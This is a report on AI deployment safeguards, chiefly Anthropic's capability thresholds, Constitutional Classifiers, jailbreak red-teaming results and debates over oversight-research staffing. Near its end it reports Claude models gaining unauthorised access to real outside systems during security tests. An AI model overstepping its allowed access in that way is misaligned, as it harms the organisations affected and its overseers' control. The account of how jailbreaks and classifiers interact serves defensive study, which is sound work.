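# Deployment safeguards teams and capability thresholds at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

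## Capability thresholds, deployment safeguards and oversight research

Deployment safeguards are the protections an AI company puts around a model once people are using it. The best known are misuse classifiers, smaller models that read what users type and what the main model answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. Companies also monitor accounts, ban some of them, and vet customers who ask for looser restrictions. From 2024, several frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level) hired more people for this work. At the same time, they promised stronger protections for any model that reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) made such promises first, and Meta and xAI came later.

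Some of these companies also employ researchers who study how people can judge and train AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. This is called oversight research, or scalable oversight. Someone who can train a good classifier can often do oversight research too, so a company that suddenly needs classifiers could easily move its oversight researchers to that work. People disagree about whether this happened and whether it did harm, and the companies publish very little staffing data that would settle it.

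### A promise with a trigger

These promises, called if-then commitments, take the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, uses the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological or chemical weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and a model that could coach a novice through the work, answering questions and spotting mistakes, would greatly increase the number of people who could make one.

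The developer picks a tripwire, the point at which a malicious user with the model's help would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model reaches that point, even a determined user must reliably be unable to get that advice from it. A terrorist must also be highly unlikely to be able to obtain the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are in effect the model. A developer that cannot ensure both should neither release nor store the model.

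Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. The ideal experiment would tell novices to build a weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the two groups. Companies instead use proxies, such as questions about biology, and most of these are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, but if it does well, the developer still does not know whether it is dangerous. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic's approach was to act as if a dangerous capability were present whenever the company could not show that it was absent.

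The tests are also designed to give early warning. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have taken without better techniques). It aimed to set the warning signs about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the real danger. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A company that follows such a policy therefore has to hire before the model that needs the safeguards exists.

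### The main policies and their dates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2 and promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the stricter ASL-3 protections in time.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models low, medium, high or critical in four kinds of risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI would release only models graded medium or lower after mitigation, and would continue developing only those graded high or lower.

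Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and said the company aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025. This first version defined the thresholds clearly but left Google to decide case by case which protections each level called for.

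Days later, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the government published on 21 May. Each company would write its own framework and set its own thresholds for the severe risks it would deem intolerable. According to the UK government's press release, in the most extreme cases the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

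All three early policies have since changed. OpenAI issued its second version on 15 April 2025 and kept only the High and Critical grades. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists revisions to its framework in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic issued a second version on 15 October 2024 and a full rewrite on 24 February 2026 that separated its own plans from recommendations it would not promise to follow alone.

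### Guarding the product and guarding the weights

In the weapons example, a user who asks the model for help and a thief who steals its weights call for different defences. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes security mitigations, meant to stop anyone from stealing or altering the weights, from deployment mitigations, meant to counter misuse of the released model. A company needs both. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it with no classifier attached, so even a perfect classifier gives no protection after a theft. Deployment mitigations are still necessary because securing the weights does not stop a user from talking the public version into helping.

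Anthropic's plans from October 2024, kept in its log of policy updates (2026), give a fair idea of the jobs on each side. Deployment safeguards need people who can train classifiers and retrain them whenever somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its restrictions. The kind developers fear most is the universal jailbreak, which a user can apply repeatedly to get answers to most questions in a forbidden area. Deployment safeguards also need red-teamers, who attack the system before outsiders do, and biologists who know which questions matter. After release, staff have to review the conversations that the classifiers flag and verify that customers asking for exemptions, such as cancer laboratories, are who they say they are.

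Security requires engineers to ensure that no employee can access the model weights alone, screen outside software, and monitor logs for intruders. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait, hire testers to try to break in, and sweep its offices for surveillance equipment. By May 2024, around 8% of Anthropic's employees worked in "security-adjacent areas", and the company expected that share to grow.

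Hardly any of those security jobs require someone who trains language models. The 8% is good evidence that protective work was growing, but almost none that safeguards work was done by people who would otherwise have done oversight research. If such diversion happened on any scale, it was probably among the people building and testing classifiers.

### Oversight research and the cost of a single error

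Developers teach language models to behave partly by having people rate their answers. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, as with a long proof, a large body of code or a plan that would take an expert weeks to check, the model learns to produce whatever looks good to them.

Researchers have tried several ways to oversee AI systems, which people may one day have to supervise even when the systems are more capable than they are. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. In AI-assisted critique, a model points out flaws that a human rater would otherwise miss. Weak-to-strong training simulates the future problem by training a strong model on the error-prone labels of a weaker one, then measuring how much of its ability the strong model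 still shows.

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) shows most clearly how this differs from guarding against bioweapons. Christiano, whose organisation helped shape Anthropic's first policy, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developer can collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens, so only its average behaviour over a long period matters.

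He gives this a formal version. A system makes T decisions in a row, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain on the results. The goal is a total outcome within O(ρk√T) of what a properly aligned system would have achieved. With ρ and k set to 1 and constants ignored, the shortfall over 10,000 decisions is about 100 units, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions it falls to 0.001 per decision. But the bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that can occur before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake, which it isn't if one decision can contribute to a pandemic.

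Christiano splits the problem of aligning AI roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes", and says he does not quite know how to formulate the catastrophe part. Debate and critique belong mostly to the low-stakes part, since they are ways of finding a good standard to train on. That work still matters because, Christiano argues, even in a world with so many limits on sudden change that no single decision could do great harm, things could go badly wrong through many small steps that people do not understand.

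Misuse classifiers for weapons fall on the other side of Christiano's division, as catastrophe avoidance, which means preventing rare, irreversible failures rather than improving average behaviour. Christiano was writing about AI systems that go wrong by themselves, so applying his division to malicious users stretches it, but the division depends on the size and permanence of the harm, whoever causes it. OpenAI's framework has a similar test, tracking a capability only if the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Averages are also a poor guide when an attacker chooses the inputs. A classifier that is right about nearly all ordinary traffic has still failed if one person finds a universal jailbreak and carries out an attack with it.

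The line between high and low stakes is not perfectly sharp, because making a weapon takes time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to patch a dangerous jailbreak promptly, for instance within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. In Christiano's terms, this is an attempt to shorten k so that the problem becomes closer to low-stakes. A patch can stop an attacker partway through, but it cannot take back answers the attacker has already saved.

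### Three links to test

The suspicion that thresholds starved oversight research is a chain of three claims, and it breaks if any one of them is false.

1. Capability thresholds caused the growth in safeguards teams.
2. The growth drew on people who were doing, or would have done, oversight research.
3. The companies did not make good the loss.

The earliest evidence on whether thresholds caused the growth is in Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the teams working on interpretability, red teaming, security, and trust and safety had needed to hire much faster for the company to have a fair chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time. He advised other companies to let policies like Anthropic's drive their teams' expansion plans. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still counts the policy's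 "forcing function" as a past success.

These statements come from a company that has reason to present its own policy as effective. Amodei spoke six weeks after the policy took effect, so some of the hiring had probably begun while the policy was still a draft, or would have happened anyway. Anthropic was already running a classifier on Claude's users in September 2023, under the lighter level 2 rules.

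Staffing plans that name a threshold and a date would be stronger evidence of a link between thresholds and staffing growth, as would growth concentrated in the areas that thresholds cover, especially biology. Similar growth at companies with vaguer thresholds would count against the link, as would growth that followed user numbers, lawsuits or new laws. Growth before any model crossed a threshold would not count against it, because threshold commitments require companies to add staff in advance.

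Staffing evidence is needed to show that safeguards teams grew by drawing on oversight researchers. The best evidence would be named researchers who moved, changes in who signs which papers, or counts of full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff on each team before and after the growth. The evidence from 2024 is weaker. Anthropic listed its Alignment Science team beside Security and Trust and Safety among those developing the ASL-3 standard. This shows that alignment researchers worked on safeguards, but not how many, for how long, or what work they gave up. Evidence that safeguards teams filled up with outside hires while oversight teams kept their people would refute the link.

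A capability threshold can also give a company a reason to hire oversight researchers, when the safeguards it requires depend on their work. Amodei listed interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, among the teams that were growing, and he expected a later safety level to require a precise understanding of those workings. OpenAI names reliable oversight of a model's actions, by people and by other AI systems, as one possible safeguard against a misaligned model.

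The claim that companies did not replace the oversight research they lost is the hardest to check, because a company could have hired new oversight researchers, paid for the work elsewhere, or found that its classifier builders had produced methods that oversight researchers could use. Evidence that oversight teams shrank, stayed small and published less would confirm it.

People also disagree about how much a loss of oversight research would matter. Christiano expects that learning to define a good objective will also help with robustness. If he is right, neglecting oversight now would weaken the defences against catastrophe later. One commenter on his essay thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, in which case the loss would matter little, but offers no data. Staffing figures can also mislead. A company that triples in size may have more oversight researchers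 than before but a smaller share of its staff doing that work, and the number matters more than the share in judging whether the research got done.

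## How Anthropic's biology threshold put researchers to work on classifiers

Anthropic is the frontier developer whose written threshold is easiest to trace to particular people's work. Its policy described a level of danger, its researchers spent part of 2024 building a defence for models at that level, and in May 2025 the company switched on the defence for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Nine months later, an employee who had helped run the policy wrote about why the researchers took on the work and whether it was a good use of their time.

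### What the policy demanded

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biology got most of the attention, and most of the tests Anthropic published of its finished classifiers used biology questions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Anthropic was already using this wording in February 2025, and version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out.

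To sell a model at that level, Anthropic has to show that the deployed system withstands persistent attempts to misuse it. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard sets seven criteria for this. The company must map the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and build several layers of defence against them. Red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help. Staff must find and fix jailbreaks quickly, decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is working, and set terms for trusted customers who get a less restricted version. Where another company hosts the model, Anthropic must document how the deployment there meets the same criteria.

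Most of this work has no end date, because somebody has to watch for jailbreaks, vet customers and check on partners for as long as the model is on sale. The Deployment Standard contains no staffing figure. The only one in the policy is for the companion Security Standard, which covers guarding the weights. Anthropic expected that standard to take roughly 5–10% of employees, a range that already included the 8% the company had reported a year earlier. Anyone who wants to know how many people worked on the classifiers has to work it out from author lists and announcements.

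Under the policy, if the defences fell short, Anthropic would first try stopgaps, such as blocking answers on the dangerous subject or using a weaker model for it. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Training could continue as long as the weights were secure enough. Without good classifiers, Anthropic could therefore lose a product, which presumably gave people outside the safety teams a reason to help.

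### Why the job fell to researchers

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them when the company made the commitment. Nobody had a reliable defence, so hiring more moderators would not have fixed the problem. Meeting the standard meant solving an open research problem on which a product launch depended. By May 2024 the company was planning to scale up its research on classifiers.

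Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to the resulting paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, that they did the work as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) commitments. Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritised the classifiers "largely because the RSP created pressure" to make models resist jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of robustness without something very much like the policy. Karnofsky also wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He started advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025.

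Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so he has a stake in whether it worked. But he makes the claim in an essay that discusses the old policy's faults at length, and he was at the company for at least the later part of the project. The researchers wrote their footnote a year before anyone was defending or attacking the policy's record. Together, his claim and the footnote are good evidence that the threshold caused this work. They are weaker evidence that the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, because jailbreaks were a popular research subject anyway and a company selling to businesses has other reasons to want them blocked.

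### Written rules, synthetic conversations and two classifiers

The method starts with a document that Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. (It is separate from the constitution Anthropic uses to shape Claude's general character.) For chemical weapons, it permits topics such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with tasks such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The list includes permitted topics because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to block all chemistry.

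The researchers then turned the rules into training data using a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse. It wrote questions on each topic in the constitution, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model filtered out any refusals. The team could therefore generate as many labelled examples as it wanted without collecting real conversations about weapons.

Attackers rarely ask plainly, so the researchers also varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent more attacks. To keep the classifiers from blocking too much, they mixed in a large pool of innocent questions, which they got from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

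The researchers used this data to train two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier examines the user's whole message and decides whether to let it through. The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots show their answers as they write them, and users won't wait for a check at the end. It has to score the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stop the text if the score goes above a set limit.

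In training, the output classifier sees the first part of an answer and estimates the probability that the whole answer is harmful. If y is the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and t₁…t_T are the tokens, the researchers minimise

λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE( y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′) ),

where the sum runs over every cut-off point T′ from 1 to T. L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. L_NTP is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, which they keep in as a stabiliser, and λ sets its weight.

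In use, one score above the limit ends the answer, so only the highest score so far matters. Training on that score alone is unstable because the classifier learns from only one token at a time. The researchers therefore began by training on each token's score separately and gradually shifted to the highest score so far, completing the shift three-quarters of the way through training.

Changing the rules means editing a document and generating new data, so the same pipeline can serve other purposes. Sharma and colleagues mention addressing threats from misaligned models as one example.

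### What the red-teamers found

The first big test was a paid competition on the platform HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively took part. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the defences worked. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made the guarded model answer all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid out $95,000.

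None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

Those partial successes matter less if an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Suppose someone gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time, as the best red-teamer did, and needs ten such answers. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only a rough illustration, because real attackers can try again and some steps are easier than others. Sharma and colleagues present their similar model as a rough illustration too.

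However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too many for a commercial product. The numbers usually quoted for Constitutional Classifiers come from an improved version, built on a smaller model and trained on rules about chemical weapons. When the researchers tested this version with machine-generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

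The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. A bigger problem is that people spent thousands of hours attacking the unusable system, while the practical one had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic partly addressed this in February 2025, when it put a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions online for a week and invited anyone to try to break it.

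In the first five days of the challenge, nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did in the last two days. One of them had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another was a borderline case. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told people when an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. Anthropic estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay thinks about ten hours is enough to jailbreak any current model, but says they spent only about five hours thinking about it.

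A determined group with months available could put in fifty hours, so the classifiers alone could not meet the standard. Anthropic also had to detect and fix jailbreaks.

### Switching on ASL-3

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released with it, stayed on the lighter ASL-2 rules, according to the two models' system card. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections. It activated them because it could no longer show that the model was safely below CBRN-3, which was reason enough under its policy.

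Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but the company had already begun preparing them because it expected that a model soon would, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. The researchers had therefore been preparing for a threshold that the company has never shown that any model crossed.

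Anthropic's policy requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which could mean stopping every attack. In the safeguards report claiming that it met this standard, Anthropic took it to mean finding the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It assumed that a would-be weapon-maker without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who could get what they needed from a short exchange. This interpretation is easier to satisfy than a requirement to stop every attack, and Anthropic both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. But it published its interpretation and reasons, so outsiders can challenge them.

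The live classifiers are one of several safeguards. Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that the live ones missed. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for access without the live classifiers, and staff vet each applicant by hand. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for stolen passwords and jailbreaks on sale.

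When a new jailbreak turns up, staff have a model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier on them. To test this, the company took about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming, trained on variations of the earlier half, and evaluated the retrained classifier on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. But the retrained classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of hard biology questions, up from 17.9%.

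Responding quickly matters because Anthropic did not expect to prevent every jailbreak. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic was betting that someone who needs months of help to build a weapon would keep losing access to that help, which requires people to be ready to respond when the next jailbreak appears.

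### The cheaper version

Companies are likely to face pressure to drop a defence that adds nearly a quarter to running costs. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried reusing calculations that the main model was already making, and found this would probably save a lot of computing with little loss of accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented the full redesign.

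Each classifier in the original pair saw only part of the conversation, and further red-teaming turned up exchanges that were harmful even though neither part looked harmful alone. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the question. This more than halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they added a small classifier that screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A false alarm from the small classifier leads to another check rather than a refusal, so it can be set to flag conversations more readily.

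In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. While Claude writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score. In an example based on an open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. They train the probe on an average over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. When the probe flags a possible problem, the system runs the larger classifier and combines the scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

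| System | Computing cost, with the older pair as 100% | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that gets a model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1% more computing when it guards Claude Opus 4.

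The saving in compute is large and easy to believe, but the other two improvements need more careful reading. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is a comparison with the 0.38% from January 2025. By the researchers' own measurements on production traffic, the older pair in the table refused 0.073%, so the last round of work cut refusals by about a third. On robustness, red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. A system no better than the older pair would have yielded about 3.7 on average, and would have yielded one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and prizes also changed between tests, so the rate of 0.0051 per thousand attempts is encouraging but not conclusive. Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find some for the version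 with a small classifier in front, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Ten million conversations a day

Even an error rate of 0.05% creates a lot of work at scale. A hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day would make 5,000 errors a day, counting each conversation as one query.

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 flags a day.

The probe would first have automatically passed about 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 conversations, to the larger classifier. The 5,000 flagged conversations are those in which a user received a refusal, and nearly all of them will be innocent. If ten users that day were trying to build a weapon and the system caught every one, they would make up one flag in 500.

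If staff review a tenth of the flags and spend five minutes on each, they do 500 reviews a day, which takes about 42 hours. At six hours of reading per shift, the company needs seven reviewers on duty each day and about ten on the payroll to cover weekends. At the 0.38% rate from 2025, the same calculation gives 38,000 flags a day and more than seventy reviewers on the payroll. At the prototype's 44% rate, there would be 4.4 million flags a day, which no company would try to review this way.

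Anthropic doesn't publish how many flags its staff read, and its offline classifiers probably do much of the sorting, so the true figures could be far lower. Whatever they are, the work grows with the number of users and recurs every day, even if no terrorist ever uses the service. Research reduces the number of reviewers a company needs, but not to zero as long as the classifiers make errors and someone checks the flags.

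Reviewing is only part of it. Karnofsky lists what else the company had to do to make the models even moderately hard to jailbreak:

- build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers;
- make them run smoothly and cheaply without weakening them too much;
- keep changing those systems as the classifiers change;
- deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked;
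- decide which customers could have exemptions;
- make sure that partners who sell Claude on their own platforms run the same classifiers under the same basic rules.

The people doing these jobs worked in different departments and had different managers and other work to do. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, held regular meetings to coordinate them. Karnofsky thinks this coordination was a large part of what the policy achieved. Without it, he says, some people would have cared about jailbreaks and others wouldn't, and the result would have been weak.

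Almost none of the work on the list requires an oversight researcher. Engineers, support staff, account managers and people with some knowledge of biology can do it, and Anthropic could hire them from outside. The author lists also support this. Cunningham et al. has 29 authors, 14 of whom are credited with building infrastructure, so much of the credited work by 2026 was engineering. The argument that classifiers diverted researchers has to rest on the earlier stage, when the classifiers still had to be invented.

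### The people who built it

The 2025 paper has more than forty authors, a few of them from outside Anthropic. Seven share first authorship: Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu, Jerry Wei, Jorrit Kruthoff, Scott Goodfriend and Euan Ong. Ethan Perez supervised the early stages with support from Sam Bowman, and Sharma later took over with support from Perez, Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan.

Several of these people had worked on overseeing AI. Sharma and Tong were joint first authors of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and Perez was its senior author. It is a study of how models tell people what they want to hear, one of the failures that oversight research tries to prevent. Wei had led a separate project on reducing sycophancy while at Google. Bowman was the lead author of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), with Perez and Kaplan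 among his co-authors, and Leike had helped run OpenAI's main team on the subject.

Their publications reflect the change of subject. In 2024 Sharma and Perez co-authored four other papers on jailbreaks or defences against them, all of which Sharma and colleagues cite.

Shortly after the classifiers paper came out, Anthropic announced a ten-person Safeguards Research Team led by Sharma. Five other members, Tong, Wei, Goodfriend, Ong and Alwin Peng, were core contributors to the paper. Taesung Lee, Ted Sumers and Giulio Zhou were also co-authors, and Erik Jones was the only member who was not. The project had begun as a response to one threshold, and it had now become a standing team that was advertising for more scientists and engineers.

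This is the most direct public evidence that safeguards work drew on people who would otherwise have done oversight research. Named researchers with a record in oversight moved to classifiers, and both the paper and a senior insider connect the move to the policy. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that "it's not obvious that this was better" than whatever else the researchers would have done, which is the point critics care about most. He still leans towards thinking it was, because he likes projects with tangible results and this one was fairly quick. Later in 2025, people argued publicly about whether such work deserves good researchers at all.

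Nobody has published a list of the projects these researchers dropped, or said how much of their time the classifiers took. Supervisors like Bowman and Leike may have given the project a few hours a week. Some of the researchers might have worked on jailbreaks anyway, as many academics did in 2024. In his footnote, Karnofsky discusses the researchers' time in general and doesn't say that they gave up oversight research.

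The new team kept some responsibility for oversight. Anthropic assigned it to monitor for misalignment, meaning models that pursue the wrong aims, as well as misuse by users. The probes in the 2026 system grew out of the company's interpretability research, and a way to spot harmful intent inside a model using little compute would help anyone trying to supervise one. How much time the team spent on misalignment is unknown.

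Sharma seems to have viewed the work favourably. In the letter he wrote on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, he counted the defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among the things he felt lucky to have worked on, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He also warned in the letter that the world was in peril, and Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him on the safety team's constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", which could be read as a complaint about diversion.

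Even if all ten members of the new team would otherwise have worked full time on oversight research, the loss was small, at ten FTE. Three of them, Sharma, Tong and Wei, had led published work on sycophancy, so publications document about three FTE of that loss.

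## The dispute over Anthropic's safeguards hiring in 2025

Later in 2025, Anthropic advertised for more people to build and run its classifiers. Dave Orr posted the advertisement on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. He had become head of Anthropic's Safeguards team a few weeks earlier, after working on similar problems at Google DeepMind. One reader replied that most people who could do the job could do something better, and a short argument followed about how much good this kind of work does.

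### What Orr was hiring for

In *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (2025), Orr gave ASL-3 as the reason for the hiring. He wrote that now that Anthropic had activated those protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the team had to do a great job in case Claude could help someone cause serious harm. Amodei and Karnofsky had also linked staffing to the policy, but they were explaining to outsiders what it had achieved, while Orr was a manager explaining why he had vacancies. His post is good evidence that the threshold led to hiring after the protections came into force, although an advertiser has reason to make the job sound important.

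Orr's team built the classifiers and probes that check every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus. Orr called this a hard modelling task because useful and dangerous content can be very similar. In cybersecurity, someone testing their employer's defences asks for much the same help as a criminal. The team therefore wanted to combine the user's question and the model's answer with information about the account and anything else that might help.

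Orr's organisation was broader than the ten-person research team under Mrinank Sharma. *Building safeguards for Claude*, which Anthropic published on 12 August 2025, lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Their work included spam, child safety and election information, which Anthropic's capability thresholds do not cover, so ASL-3 can't be the only reason the organisation grew. Orr's advertisement was for the part that dealt with dangerous capabilities.

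He wanted people with a strong background in applied or research machine learning, at several levels of seniority. He added, "No specific safety experience needed." If Anthropic hires someone who used to detect fraud for a bank, oversight research loses nobody. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was also recruiting analysts on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Hiring them probably takes nobody from oversight research either, since their jobs presumably call for knowledge of weapons more than of machine learning.

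But the advertisement shows only whom Anthropic would consider, not whom it hired. Orr also posted it on a forum full of people who worry about misaligned AI, some of whom might otherwise have gone into oversight research. Engineers new to the field have to choose between safeguards and oversight research too. If one picks safeguards, oversight research loses a potential researcher but no team's headcount falls, so the loss is harder to detect than a move by a published researcher such as Sharma.

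### The case against taking the job

The critical commenter argued that improving Anthropic's defences against misuse reduces "P(doom)", forum shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, much less than work on misalignment does. The commenter gave several reasons:

- Misuse is a smaller danger than misalignment.
- Misuse through a company's own service, where the company keeps the weights and can run classifiers, is much closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution.
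- Protecting that service does nothing about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or about stolen models.
- Most of the remaining risk comes from other companies' models, and better defences at Anthropic probably won't spread to them. Work on misalignment might improve safety at several companies.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, made much the same case on 27 August 2025. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he said that misuse through a company's service was a relatively small problem and that weight theft and misalignment were much larger ones.

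The reasons are stronger together than separately, because they multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that misuse makes up a fifth of the catastrophic risk from AI and misalignment the rest. Suppose also that half of the misuse risk runs through companies' own services, and that Anthropic's models account for a quarter of that half. Perfect safeguards at Anthropic would then remove

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.5%

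of the total risk. If the problem is already close to solved, one more engineer removes only a sliver of that 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and the commenter gave none, but they make it easier to see how much depends on each reason.

### How misuse compares with misalignment

Anthropic's 2025 assessments of the models it was selling were evidence against the critic's view. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon. In a report dated 28 October 2025, it judged the risk that its deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". It also said its scaling policy had so far come into force mainly because of misuse by people. The policy included commitments on misalignment, but no model had reached the threshold for them. Anthropic's thresholds therefore created classifier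 jobs before they created comparable demand for work on misalignment.

The critic was talking about future models, though, and misalignment became less hypothetical in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found no other case as bad. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

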